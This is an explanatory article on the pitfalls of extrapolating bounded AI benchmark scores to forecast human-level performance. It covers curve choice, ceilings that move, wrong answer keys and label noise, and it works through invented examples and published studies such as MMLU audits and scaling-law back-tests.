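# Pitfalls of extrapolating bounded benchmark metrics to predict human-level performance

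## How a benchmark score becomes a forecast of human-level AI

Benchmark extrapolation is a method of forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI). A forecaster collects the scores that successive AI systems have reached on a standard test, extends the trend, and finds the date when it reaches the human score on the same test. Many forecasters then treat that date as the one when AI will be as good as people at the skill, or even the job, that the test is meant to measure. The method is appealing because it starts from published numbers. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count this among its strengths, but they add that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

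Most test scores have a maximum, which makes them harder to extrapolate. A system that has gained 20 points a year to reach 80% can gain only 20 more, however much it improves.

### Benchmarks and their scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, sentences to translate, photographs to label or software bugs to fix. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s. DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored work in which competitors had the same task and public training data, and a referee scored their entries. Researchers who were used to getting results twice a year could now check an idea every hour.

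Accuracy is the share of tasks that a system gets right. A system with 850 right answers out of 1,000 has an accuracy of 85%. Error rate is the share that it gets wrong, here 15%. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the general form, an average over all the items in the test:

R(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of items, f(xᵢ) is the system's answer to item i, yᵢ is the answer in the key, and ℓ is the penalty for any difference between them. If the penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, R is the error rate.

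Many tasks have no single right answer, and for these researchers often use an overlap score, which measures how closely an output matches a reference made by people. BLEU, which dates from 2001, does this for translation by comparing a machine's wording with a human translator's. In medical imaging a common choice is the Dice coefficient, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) defines as follows:

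Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A is the area the program marks, B is the area an expert marks, and A ∩ B is the area they share. Suppose a doctor outlines a tumour of 100 pixels, and the program marks 80 pixels, 72 of them inside the doctor's outline. The Dice coefficient is then 2 × 72 / (80 + 100), or 0.80. It would be 0 if the two areas did not overlap and 1 if they were identical.

Accuracy, error rate and overlap scores are bounded metrics, meaning they cannot pass a fixed limit. They are popular because a computer can calculate them in minutes, anyone can repeat the measurement, and a single number lets outsiders rank systems they do not understand. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt gives a more careful defence in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, pointing out that in the image recognition research of the 2010s,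 a model that beat its rivals on one test usually beat them on others too. The scores themselves did not carry over, even between similar tests. This matters for forecasting because a forecaster needs the score, rather than the ranking, to predict when a model will reach a fixed level.

### Four steps from a score to a date

The fixed line is the human baseline, the score that a stated group of people got, or that researchers estimate they would get, on the benchmark. Human parity is the claim that a system's score equals or beats that baseline. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, charts progress in just these terms: it gives the best score of each year as a percentage of the human baseline, so that 105% stands for a result 5% better than people's. (On a test where people get 90%, no system can ever rise above 111% on such a chart.)

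The forecasting inference has four steps:

1. Plot the scores of successive systems against time, or against training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a system.
2. Extend the trend.
3. Note where it crosses the human baseline.
4. Conclude that AI will then do the job as people do it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score supports a wider claim only with further assumptions, which researchers should state and test. Each of the four steps adds one such assumption.

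Plotted scores are reliable only if the answer key is right, the systems did not see the questions during training, and there are enough questions to limit the effect of luck. An accuracy of 90% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way. The test conditions also have to be the same for every system, because easier conditions can raise a score even when the system is no better. If the horizontal axis shows compute, the forecaster also has to predict how fast compute will grow in order to turn it into dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models has grown by a factor of four to six a year since 2010. At those rates, a hundredfold increase takes between 2.6 and 3.3 years.

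Extending the trend means assuming that the chosen curve is correct. A straight line, an exponential and an S-shaped curve can all pass close to the same few points and then diverge.

The crossing point is meaningful only if the human score was measured fairly. *BetterBench* (2024), a set of quality criteria for benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only to benchmarks that report a human score and explain how they obtained it, including whether the people tested were average or expert. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. Test makers often use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or paid online workers. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*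 that the meaning of "human level" varies with the benchmark and the people sampled.

The conclusion about the job assumes that the test represents the work. A test has what psychologists call construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks for narrow, practical tasks, where one can check the test against actual use. They object to treating a score on a particular collection of items as a measure of something as broad as "language understanding".

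### The logistic curve and the logit

A common choice of curve for a bounded score is the logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from a floor to a ceiling. In its simplest form the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1 (that is, 100%):

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here p(t) is the score at time t, m is the time when the score reaches 50%, k sets the steepness, and e is about 2.718. If m is year 6 and k is 0.8, the score in year 8 is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.6)), or about 83%.

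*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assumes that accuracy rises roughly in line with a system's ability, except where the test is much too hard or much too easy for it. That is a reason to expect an S-shape. A weak system fails nearly everything, so a modest improvement hardly shows. In the middle range, many tasks come within reach at about the same time, and the score climbs quickly. Near the top, only a few hard tasks remain, so the score climbs slowly again. The steepness of the middle section depends on how widely the tasks differ in difficulty. Scores may still not follow an S-shape over time, because ability may grow faster in some years than in others.

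The curve's limits can also differ from 0 and 100%. Ho and colleagues note that guessing alone earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and that mistakes in the test can hold scores below 100%. Researchers therefore often estimate the limits from the data. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses a curve with an adjustable ceiling, and *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses one with both an adjustable ceiling and an adjustable floor.

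The logit reverses the simple logistic curve. It is the logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

At 90% the odds are 9 to 1, so the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, is 2.2. At 99% the odds are 99 to 1 and the logit is 4.6, while at 50% the logit is 0. The nine points from 90% to 99% therefore cover slightly more distance on the logit scale than the forty points from 50% to 90%. If a score follows the simple logistic curve, its logit follows a straight line, which forecasters can easily extend.

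### An invented test, taken through the four steps

Suppose an insurer writes a test of 1,000 household claims. Each item has a policy and a one-page account of the damage, and the test-taker must work out how much the insurer owes. Twenty experienced claims handlers take the test and average 90%. The best AI system scores 2% in year 1, then 4%, 8%, 17%, 31%, 50% and 69% over the next six years.

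The plot can already mislead. The insurer may have let the year 7 system use a calculator but not the earlier ones, in which case part of the rise from 50% to 69% comes from a change in the exam. The answer key may also be wrong for 80 of the claims, which would limit even a faultless system's expected score to 92%.

Suppose one forecaster extends the trend at the end of year 3, with only the first three scores available, and another does so at the end of year 7, using the latest three. The table gives the year each would expect AI to reach 90%, for each of three curves.

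| Curve | Forecast from years 1–3 | Forecast from years 5–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 30.4 | 8.1 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling 100% | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling 92% | 11.5 | 10.1 |

Straight-line extrapolation does worst because its forecast depends so heavily on which scores are used. A line fitted to the early scores puts human-level performance a generation away, while one fitted to the later scores puts it barely a year away. Six months after reaching human level, the second line would pass 100%, which is impossible. The logistic forecasts are much closer together, but the choice of ceiling still moves the date by more than a year, and the scores up to year 7 don't show which ceiling is right. If the ceiling had been 89%, a forecaster who knew this would have predicted that the score would never reach human level.

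The forecast also depends on which people set the human baseline and how they are tested. If the insurer had tested trainees and they had averaged 70%, the system would reach their level on the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% within a month of its year 7 result, more than a year and a half before it matched the experienced handlers. The handlers' 90% may also understate what they can do, if the test gave them three minutes for a claim that gets twenty in the office.

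If the system does reach 90%, it will make as many mistakes as the handlers, but not necessarily the same ones. The handlers may slip on borderline cases worth a few pounds, while the system occasionally pays for a whole house on an expired policy. Accuracy counts each of these as one error. The test also doesn't cover much of the handlers' work, such as telephoning claimants, chasing missing receipts, and noticing when the same photograph appears in two claims. The insurer may still be able to use the system before it reaches 90%. If staff can pick out the simple claims in advance, a system that scores 50% overall might settle those reliably in year 6 and leave the rest to people.

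### Why the date can be too early or too late

Several faults in benchmark extrapolation make AI seem closer to human-level performance than it is, though extrapolation does not always err in this direction. A straight line drawn through the steep middle of an S-curve reaches the human baseline too early, as does a curve with too high a ceiling. A weak human sample lowers that baseline, and a test made of neatly defined tasks makes the job look easier than it is.

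Other errors make the forecast date too late. If the true ceiling of the insurance test is 92%, the straight line drawn in year 7 gave a date about two years too early, but the one drawn in year 3 gave a date some twenty years too late. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, considers the second error more serious for tasks at which current systems still fail almost completely. A straight line through such scores may put saturation, the point at which the best systems score too near the ceiling for the test to distinguish them, decades or even centuries away. Erdil grants that extending past trends is often the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress on tasks that AI can already do with some minimal competence. However, forecasters who use only that method tend to underestimate how many tasks future systems will manage that current ones cannot do at all. Basing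 the human baseline on the best specialists also makes the date too late if the job needs only ordinary competence.

The errors can also offset one another. A forecaster who overestimates both the rate of progress and the score that counts as human-level may still predict the right year, so one correct forecast is weak evidence that its assumptions were sound.

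## Fitting a curve to a score that must flatten

A forecast of when a bounded score will reach the human baseline depends on when the chosen curve bends and the level at which it flattens. The scores available at the time usually provide little evidence about either.

### The usual curves

A straight line, p = a + bt, adds the same number of points every year. Some forecasters clip it, replacing every value above the ceiling C with C itself:

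p(t) = min(C, a + bt)

Clipping a fitted line at the maximum score removes impossible scores but does not change the date when the line reaches a human baseline below that maximum. A clipped line also implies that systems will master the last and hardest questions as quickly as the easier ones.

Multiplying the simple logistic curve by C moves its ceiling from 100% to C:

p(t) = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

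This curve is steepest when the score is half of C, and slows from there on.

A power law describes the error rather than the score. If x is training compute, then

error(x) = E + A × x^(−b)

E is the error that no amount of compute removes, so the ceiling on the score is 1 − E. The constants A and b are positive. If b is 0.1, ten times as much compute removes about 21% of the error above E. Power laws work well for a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text, but less well for accuracy. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that simple power laws have no inflection point, where a curve stops getting steeper and starts to level off. Many measured curves have one because they stay flat at first and only then begin to improve.

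### Three scores, six forecasts

Suppose the best systems score 20%, 35% and 50% on a test in years 0, 1 and 2, and people average 90%. A straight line passes through all three scores. The other curves in the table pass through the first and last scores and close to the middle one. For the power laws, suppose also that compute grows by the same factor every year.

| Curve | Score in year 1 | Score in year 4 | Year it reaches 90% |
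|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 35.0% | 80.0% | 4.7 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 33.3% | 80.0% | 5.2 |
| Logistic, ceiling 92% | 33.6% | 76.9% | 7.0 |
| Logistic, ceiling 88% | 33.7% | 75.2% | never |
| Power law, no remaining error | 36.8% | 68.8% | 8.8 |
| Power law, remaining error 8% | 37.0% | 67.5% | 13.3 |

All six curves come within about two points of the 35% that the system scored in year 1. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck can move a score of 35% by three points either way, so a forecaster in year 2 has no statistical reason to reject any of them. A bigger test would not help much. The logistic curves with ceilings of 100% and 88% differ by only 0.4 points in year 1, and reducing the margin of error to that size would take about 50,000 questions. Even in year 4, the straight line and the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% give the same score.

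The reason lies in the logistic curve's rate of growth, which is

dp/dt = k × p × (1 − p/C)

The ceiling appears only in the last bracket. When the score is 20%, the bracket is 0.80 for a ceiling of 100% and 0.78 for a ceiling of 92%, a difference that a slightly larger k can offset. When the score is 85%, the bracket is 0.15 for the higher ceiling and 0.08 for the lower one, so progress is about half as fast with the lower ceiling. A forecaster can therefore begin to estimate the ceiling from the data only when the score is near it, and by then the forecast has lost most of its value. Estimating the ceiling earlier requires evidence other than the trend, such as a check of the answer key.

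### Extrapolating from GPT-3

Lukas Finnveden faced this problem in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). The paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had reported benchmark scores for eight models of different sizes. Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and rescaled each score so that 0 stood for random guessing and 1 for the highest score that seemed possible. Finnveden then plotted these scores against the logarithm of each model's loss, and used published scaling laws, which relate loss to a model's size, training data and compute, to estimate how much compute each further improvement would take.

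Plotting the scores directly against model size would have been simpler but misleading. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which was more than was efficient for the small models. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so a line through the scores would have understated what a larger model could gain with a suitable amount of data.

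Finnveden largely guessed the maximum scores, assuming they were about 5% above human scores where those were available. For translation, Finnveden had no good evidence and set the maximum BLEU score "somewhat arbitrarily" at 55%. The bend in the curves was just as uncertain, since few of the scores were past the halfway point. Finnveden therefore fitted both straight lines and logistic curves, expecting the lines to be too optimistic above 90%. The logistic curves seemed the better central guess, but they were more likely to be too low than too high because they started to bend immediately, while the scores still looked straight.

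Finnveden concluded that near-maximum scores would take at least 1,000 times as much compute, costing around $1 billion in 2020 prices. Finnveden thought such scores were more likely than not with 100,000 to a million times as much, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware might reduce that cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. Finnveden expected that a model with near-maximum scores would still be much worse than people at many important tasks, and did not treat these estimates as a forecast of human-level AI.

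The first test came in 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden added PaLM's scores to the graph without refitting the logistic curves. Its average score was almost exactly on the curve. PaLM did better than expected on SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, and as expected on common-sense reasoning and reading. It did worse than expected on question answering, sentence completion and puzzles about which person a pronoun refers to.

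Finnveden was cautious about this success. The average gave every category the same weight for no good reason, and the ceilings were still guesses. Training methods should have improved in the two years since GPT-3, which should have put PaLM above the curve, so a result on the curve was slightly disappointing. The scaling laws were also out of date, because newer research had found a more efficient balance between model size and data.

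In 2023 Finnveden updated the graph with the newer scaling laws and added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. PaLM-2 repeated PaLM's pattern, though Finnveden had to rely on a leaked report of its size and could only narrow its compute to a nearly fourfold range. For GPT-4, OpenAI had published scores on just four of the more than twenty benchmarks. GPT-4 scored above its curve on school science questions, on the curve for everyday common sense, and below it on pronoun puzzles and on reading problems that involve arithmetic, but its average was again on trend.

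The predicted average held up for three successive models, even though scores on individual benchmarks fell both above and below their predictions. But none of the three used close to 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, so their results tested only the early part of the curve, not the prediction of where it would end.

### Back-tests and the case for averages

A forecaster can back-test a curve without waiting for new models by fitting it to the results of smaller models and comparing its predictions with the withheld results of larger ones. David Owen did this in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. He used 36 model sizes from 11 model designs, with training compute that varied by a factor of 100,000.

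Owen fitted logistic curves to average scores on two large collections of tasks, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU. For models left out of the fit, which had up to ten times as much compute as the models in it, the predictions were off by six percentage points on average. For single tasks, the average error was 18 points in the 2024 version of the paper. More than half of the tasks had errors below 10%, but a minority, especially tasks scored as multiple choice, had very large errors that account for much of the average. The curves still predicted single tasks much better than chance, and better than assuming each task's past average.

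Averaging helps because early improvement on one task can offset late improvement on another. If the errors on 20 tasks were independent and typically 18 points each, the error in the average score would be about four points. Errors shared across tasks, such as those caused by a general improvement in training methods, do not cancel.

The back-tests also show when the method is weakest. The error grows as the forecast reaches further ahead, and a curve fitted only to models with poor scores predicts badly, because it has to guess when the steep rise will come. (How sudden such a rise looks also depends on the scoring scale.)

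A six-point error in the score shifts the predicted date more where the curve is flatter. In the middle of the worked example, the score rises by 15 points a year, so the error shifts the date by about five months. Later, on the logistic curve with a ceiling of 92%, the score rises only from 84% in year 5 to 90% in year 7, so the same error shifts the date by two years. A method can therefore predict scores well but still do badly at predicting when they will cross a human baseline near the ceiling.

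Owen estimated by extrapolation that models would reach human-level performance on BIG-Bench, taken as 80%, at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute), with a 90% chance of reaching it by 5 × 10²⁶. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If compute for leading models continued to grow four- to sixfold a year, it would pass 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP within about a year of GPT-4's release and 5 × 10²⁶ after about two.

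Later evidence suggests that Owen's forecast was, if anything, cautious. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated that 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixtieth of Owen's central figure, was enough to score 70% on BIG-Bench Hard. The comparison is loose because their estimate describes the best 2% of models after further training, while Owen's curve runs through the middle of the results.

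Predictions can be more accurate still when one developer controls the whole experiment. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models with the same design and data as two much larger ones, using about 1% of the larger models' compute. They predicted each large model's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark, then used a logistic curve to convert that loss into an accuracy. On MMLU, they predicted 48.4% and 51.3% for the two models, which scored 49.0% and 51.6%. Their predictions for three other benchmarks were within about two points. On the remaining four, their predictions missed by an average of 6.9 points, and on one set of difficult science questions the predictions were more than ten points too low for both models.

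Bhagia and colleagues made their task easier in two ways. They left out two benchmarks because the small models' scores on them did not rise steadily with scale. They also added an artificial data point to each fit, with a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%, to keep noisy data from distorting the curve. This point supplied information about the ceiling that the small models could not provide.

### Good fits that predict badly

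HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks that Bhagia and colleagues predicted well, asks which of four endings best completes a description of an everyday scene. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to predict scores on the same benchmark differently. They fitted a logistic curve to the accuracy of a single language model, OLMo-3-7B, against the logarithm of the number of training steps. They used the first 80,000 steps to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training.

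The curve closely matched the scores from the first 80,000 steps, which gave no sign that it would overshoot the final score by about 11 percentage points. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) was 0.11, which is the size of the miss because there was only one final score to predict.

Patel and colleagues repeated the test on nine other benchmarks. The logistic curve's error was almost zero on one and 13 points on another, and averaged 5.5 points across all ten. The curve predicted slightly too low a score on one set of pronoun puzzles, so it does not always overestimate. A curve based on the model's general text-prediction loss did no better, with an average error of 5.9 points.

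Their own method reduced the average error to 2.4 points. They gave the model a written solution and measured, for example, how often the solution's next word was among the model's top guesses. This measure can improve before the model can solve the problem alone, so it provides information that a right-or-wrong score leaves out. They tested the method on the training of one model, and the ten benchmarks did not include hard reasoning problems.

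*Hinted Scaling Laws* deals with the more extreme case in which small models get almost everything wrong. Fitting a logistic curve to such scores is close to guesswork, because many very different curves start near zero. A curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that a much larger one would solve nearly 100% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but that model solved 12%.

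To remedy this, the researchers gave the models hints by showing them part of a worked solution. They varied how much they revealed and fitted one curve relating the score to both scale and hint level. They then set the hint level to zero to predict the score on the original test. This forecast from the same two Qwen2.5 models was three points off instead of 88. The median error across the study's model families and benchmarks fell from 21 points to 4.3.

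The ordinary curve could also predict too low a score. The largest model in the Delphi series solved 25.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. With hints, the researchers predicted this score to within three points from models with at most a thousandth of that model's compute. The ordinary curve was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when it included models with a tenth of the compute. But the typical error of the hinted forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when the researchers used one training run for most of the smaller model sizes instead of an average over three.

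These failures affect more than a few benchmarks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how well a model's loss predicts its performance on particular tasks. The relationship closely followed a straight line, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could also change the trend completely. The other 61% were not necessarily unpredictable, since a different curve might have fitted them. But on some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, or do worse for a while and then improve (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026). An ordinary logistic curve can only rise, so it cannot describe either pattern.

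### Ceilings that move and trends that break

A trend can level off because the test has a fixed ceiling, but also because current training methods have reached their limit. In the second case, a better method can raise the curve. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a logistic curve to the score that only the best 2% of one period's models exceeded at each level of compute. They then checked the curve against the next period's models, usually three months later.

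On four of the benchmarks, the curve still fit newer models, with the share at or below it within two points of the intended 98%. On the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark, newer models kept rising above it. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score on those problems rose from 3% among the earliest models to 94% among the latest. On MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Taking the early mathematics scores as the limit for models of that size would have underestimated what they could attain by about 90 points.

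The four stable benchmarks give forecasters only limited reassurance, because Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models over the same range of compute. They did not test whether the curve predicts the scores of models larger than any used to fit it.

One response is to use a curve that can change direction. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, joined several power laws smoothly at points called breaks. With a single break the formula is

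y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error or another measure of performance, x is the scale, and a is the value that y approaches as x grows. The break is at d, and f determines how gradual it is. When x is far below d, the last bracket is close to 1 and the curve is a power law with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, the bracket shrinks in proportion to x^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. A model that improves slowly at first and then quickly has a small c₀ and a large c₁.

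Caballero and colleagues found that a few breaks were often enough, and that these curves extrapolated accurately in their tests. But the formula is so flexible that a close fit to past data is weak evidence that the curve is right. A curve with one break has six adjustable numbers, while the worked example has only three scores, and with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve. The early data also cannot determine the position of a break that lies wholly in the future.

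Forecasters who know that growth must end can also predict its end too early. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. METR had described the trend as exponential. The S-shaped model fitted the past data better and predicted a plateau in the near future. But it also had more adjustable parameters, and the paper warns that the comparison was not rigorous for this reason.

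Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) puts this forecast first in a list of those that predicted a trend would flatten too early, ahead of official projections for solar power and birth rates. It also uses the airspeed record to show that growth can continue past a single S-curve, since jets took over after propeller aircraft reached their limit. METR's measure, unlike accuracy, has no fixed maximum that would force it to level off. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that the trend was still exponential as of METR's last update, in May 2026.

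## How wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

Even a perfectly competent system loses marks on questions that have a wrong answer in the key or no single right answer. The attainable ceiling is the highest expected score for such a system, and a forecaster can estimate it by auditing the questions.

### From true accuracy to observed accuracy

Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, and a the system's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the questions with a correct key. Let c be the probability that the system gives the same wrong answer as a wrong key. The system earns marks by answering the sound questions correctly, which contributes a(1 − e), and by matching wrong keys, which contributes ec:

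observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + ec

A perfectly competent system has a = 1, so

ceiling = 1 − e(1 − c)

Suppose 6% of the answer keys are wrong and the system never matches them, so c is 0 and the ceiling is 94%. A system with a true error rate of 8% has an observed accuracy of 0.92 × 0.94, or 86.5%, and an observed error rate of 13.5%. A later system with a true error rate of 2% has an observed error rate of 7.9%. A 75% drop in the true error rate therefore appears as a drop of about 42% in the observed error rate.

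The table extends the example to a series of systems whose true error rate halves every year.

| Year | True error | Observed error | Fall in observed error since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 13.5% | |
| 1 | 4% | 9.8% | 28% |
| 2 | 2% | 7.9% | 19% |
| 3 | 1% | 6.9% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 6.5% | 7% |

Anyone who saw only the observed error would conclude that progress was slowing down, although the true error rate fell by half each time.

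A forecaster who knows the share of wrong keys (e) and how often the system matches them (c) can calculate the system's true error rate from its score, but near the ceiling the result depends heavily on e. For a system that scores 93% and never matches a wrong key, the true error rate is 1.1% if 6% of the keys are wrong and 3.1% if 4% are, so underestimating e by two points almost triples the estimate.

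Wrong keys lower people's scores too. In the invented insurance test, the claims handlers averaged 90% although 8% of the keys were wrong. If they never matched a wrong key, they were right on about 98% of the claims with correct keys, and a system would have to be just as accurate to reach their score. The crossing date then still marks equal accuracy, as long as people and systems match wrong keys equally often. Wrong keys cause a bigger problem when the human baseline is an estimate of what people would score with a perfect key. If that estimate is 95% and the ceiling is 94%, no system can reach the baseline by giving correct answers.

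### Four kinds of label noise

The simplest kind of error is a wrong key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) gives an example from SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems. The question describes 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the answer in the key is 2.

Ambiguous or defective questions are harder to fix than wrong answer keys, because changing the key doesn't correct the question. One problem in GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, begins with ten cattle stalls and then divides some new cows among twenty stalls. Systems don't always lose marks on such questions. If a question has two reasonable readings and the key follows one, a competent system will match the key about half the time.

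An over-strict grader can reject a right answer even when the key is correct. Many mathematics benchmarks let a system write its answer freely and use a second language model, called a judge, to compare that answer with the key. If the judge rejects a share g of correct answers, accuracy on the questions with correct keys falls from a to a(1 − g). With 6% wrong keys and a judge that rejects 2% of correct answers, the ceiling drops from 94% to 92.1%.

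Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter than the Judge*, measured this on Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. Two judges graded the same answers from five models, and mathematicians then examined 100 of the judges' 338 disagreements about GPT-5's answers. Excluding cases where the problem or its answer key was at fault, the older judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. In one case, the expressions differed only in how GPT-5 had simplified a fraction.

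The choice of judge affected models differently. The older judge scored one model 3.3 points lower than the newer judge did on the easiest problems and 12 points lower on the hardest, but it scored two other models slightly higher on the hardest problems. A single ceiling for the whole test is therefore only an approximation, and it may be least accurate for the hard problems on which later progress depends.

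Real disagreement among people is different again, since nobody has made a mistake. Suppose 60% of readers would call a comment angry and 40% would call it disappointed. If the benchmark grades each answer against one randomly chosen reader, a system can do no better than always answer "angry", and it will be wrong 40% of the time. For a single item, the error that no system can remove is

irreducible error = 1 − max p(y)

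where p(y) is the share of people who would choose label y, and max p(y) is the share for the most popular label.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, applied this formula to GoEmotions, about 58,000 texts that people labelled as neutral or with any of 27 emotions. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, a typical classifier had an error rate of 38.8%, of which Inoshita cautiously estimated that 15.0 percentage points were irreducible. After trying other settings, Inoshita concluded that at least about a third of the classifier's error was irreducible, and found a similar pattern for irony and offensive language.

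That third is a minimum. Other methods put the irreducible share at 90% or more, and one gave an impossible 103%. The estimates vary so much because each text has only 3.4 annotators on average, and three annotators may all agree even when a sizeable minority of people would disagree. The evidence shows that the ceiling is well below 100%, but not whether the classifier has reached it.

Agreement between people does not limit a system's score either, as Inoshita notes, citing earlier simulations. In the angry comment example, two random readers agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a system that always gives the majority answer is right 60% of the time. The system would beat a human baseline based on agreement without understanding the comment any better than the readers do.

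### What audits have found

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) was the first systematic study of label errors across many benchmarks, covering ten standard test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm compared each label with a trained model's predictions and flagged the labels that were probably wrong. Five online workers then checked each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where only a sample was checked. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for quick sketches.

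Later audits of language benchmarks found higher error rates. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and found that more than 9% of the 5,700 questions were faulty. The estimate for the whole exam was lower, at 6.49%, because the sample weighted every subject equally regardless of its size.

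The share of faulty questions varied widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the questions had a fault, including one whose keyed answer was to send the US army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. In college chemistry, some errors arose when software copied questions from their original source, turning the end of a long question into option A and dropping option D.

The virology results provide a check on the formula. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, scored 57% on all virology questions but 93% on the sound ones, which moved it from 16th place to joint first. With e = 0.57 and a = 0.93, the formula gives a c of about 0.3, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. If c were also 0.3 across MMLU, the ceiling for the whole exam would be 95.5% rather than the 93.5% found by subtracting every faulty question.

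Vendrow and colleagues looked at 15 older benchmarks that developers had largely stopped using. Scores on such tests tend to level off around 90–95%, and developers often assume that the remaining errors are label noise. The researchers gave the questions to several leading models and manually checked every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed bad questions and corrected wrong keys to make "platinum" versions, on which a score of 100% should be possible.

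The assumption was only partly right. On most of the benchmarks, label noise explained more than half of the models' failures. But real errors remained, and on most of the platinum versions no model scored 100%. One question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, the leading ones of January 2025, answered that "it" referred to the pen rather than the coffee. A score that has stopped rising at 95% therefore doesn't prove that systems have reached the ceiling.

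The results for GSM8K also show that models can be marked right on faulty questions. Vendrow and colleagues report an error rate of 5%, but in their random sample of 300 questions they removed 26 and corrected one, which is 9%. If models were marked wrong on every faulty question, a 9% error rate would limit scores to 91%, yet leading models already scored about 95%. If both the 9% and 95% figures are right, the models must have matched the key on at least four-ninths of the faulty questions. This can happen because many badly written questions still have an obvious intended meaning.

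### The case of Humanity's Last Exam

The highest error rates come from a much harder test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), which collected 2,500 expert-level questions and rejected submissions that leading models could already answer. This filter made the test harder, but it also raised the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models correctly answer 80% of the others but never match a wrong key. Of every 100 questions submitted, the filter keeps 19 with correct keys and all five with wrong keys, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. If models could answer 95% of the questions with correct keys, it would rise to 51%.

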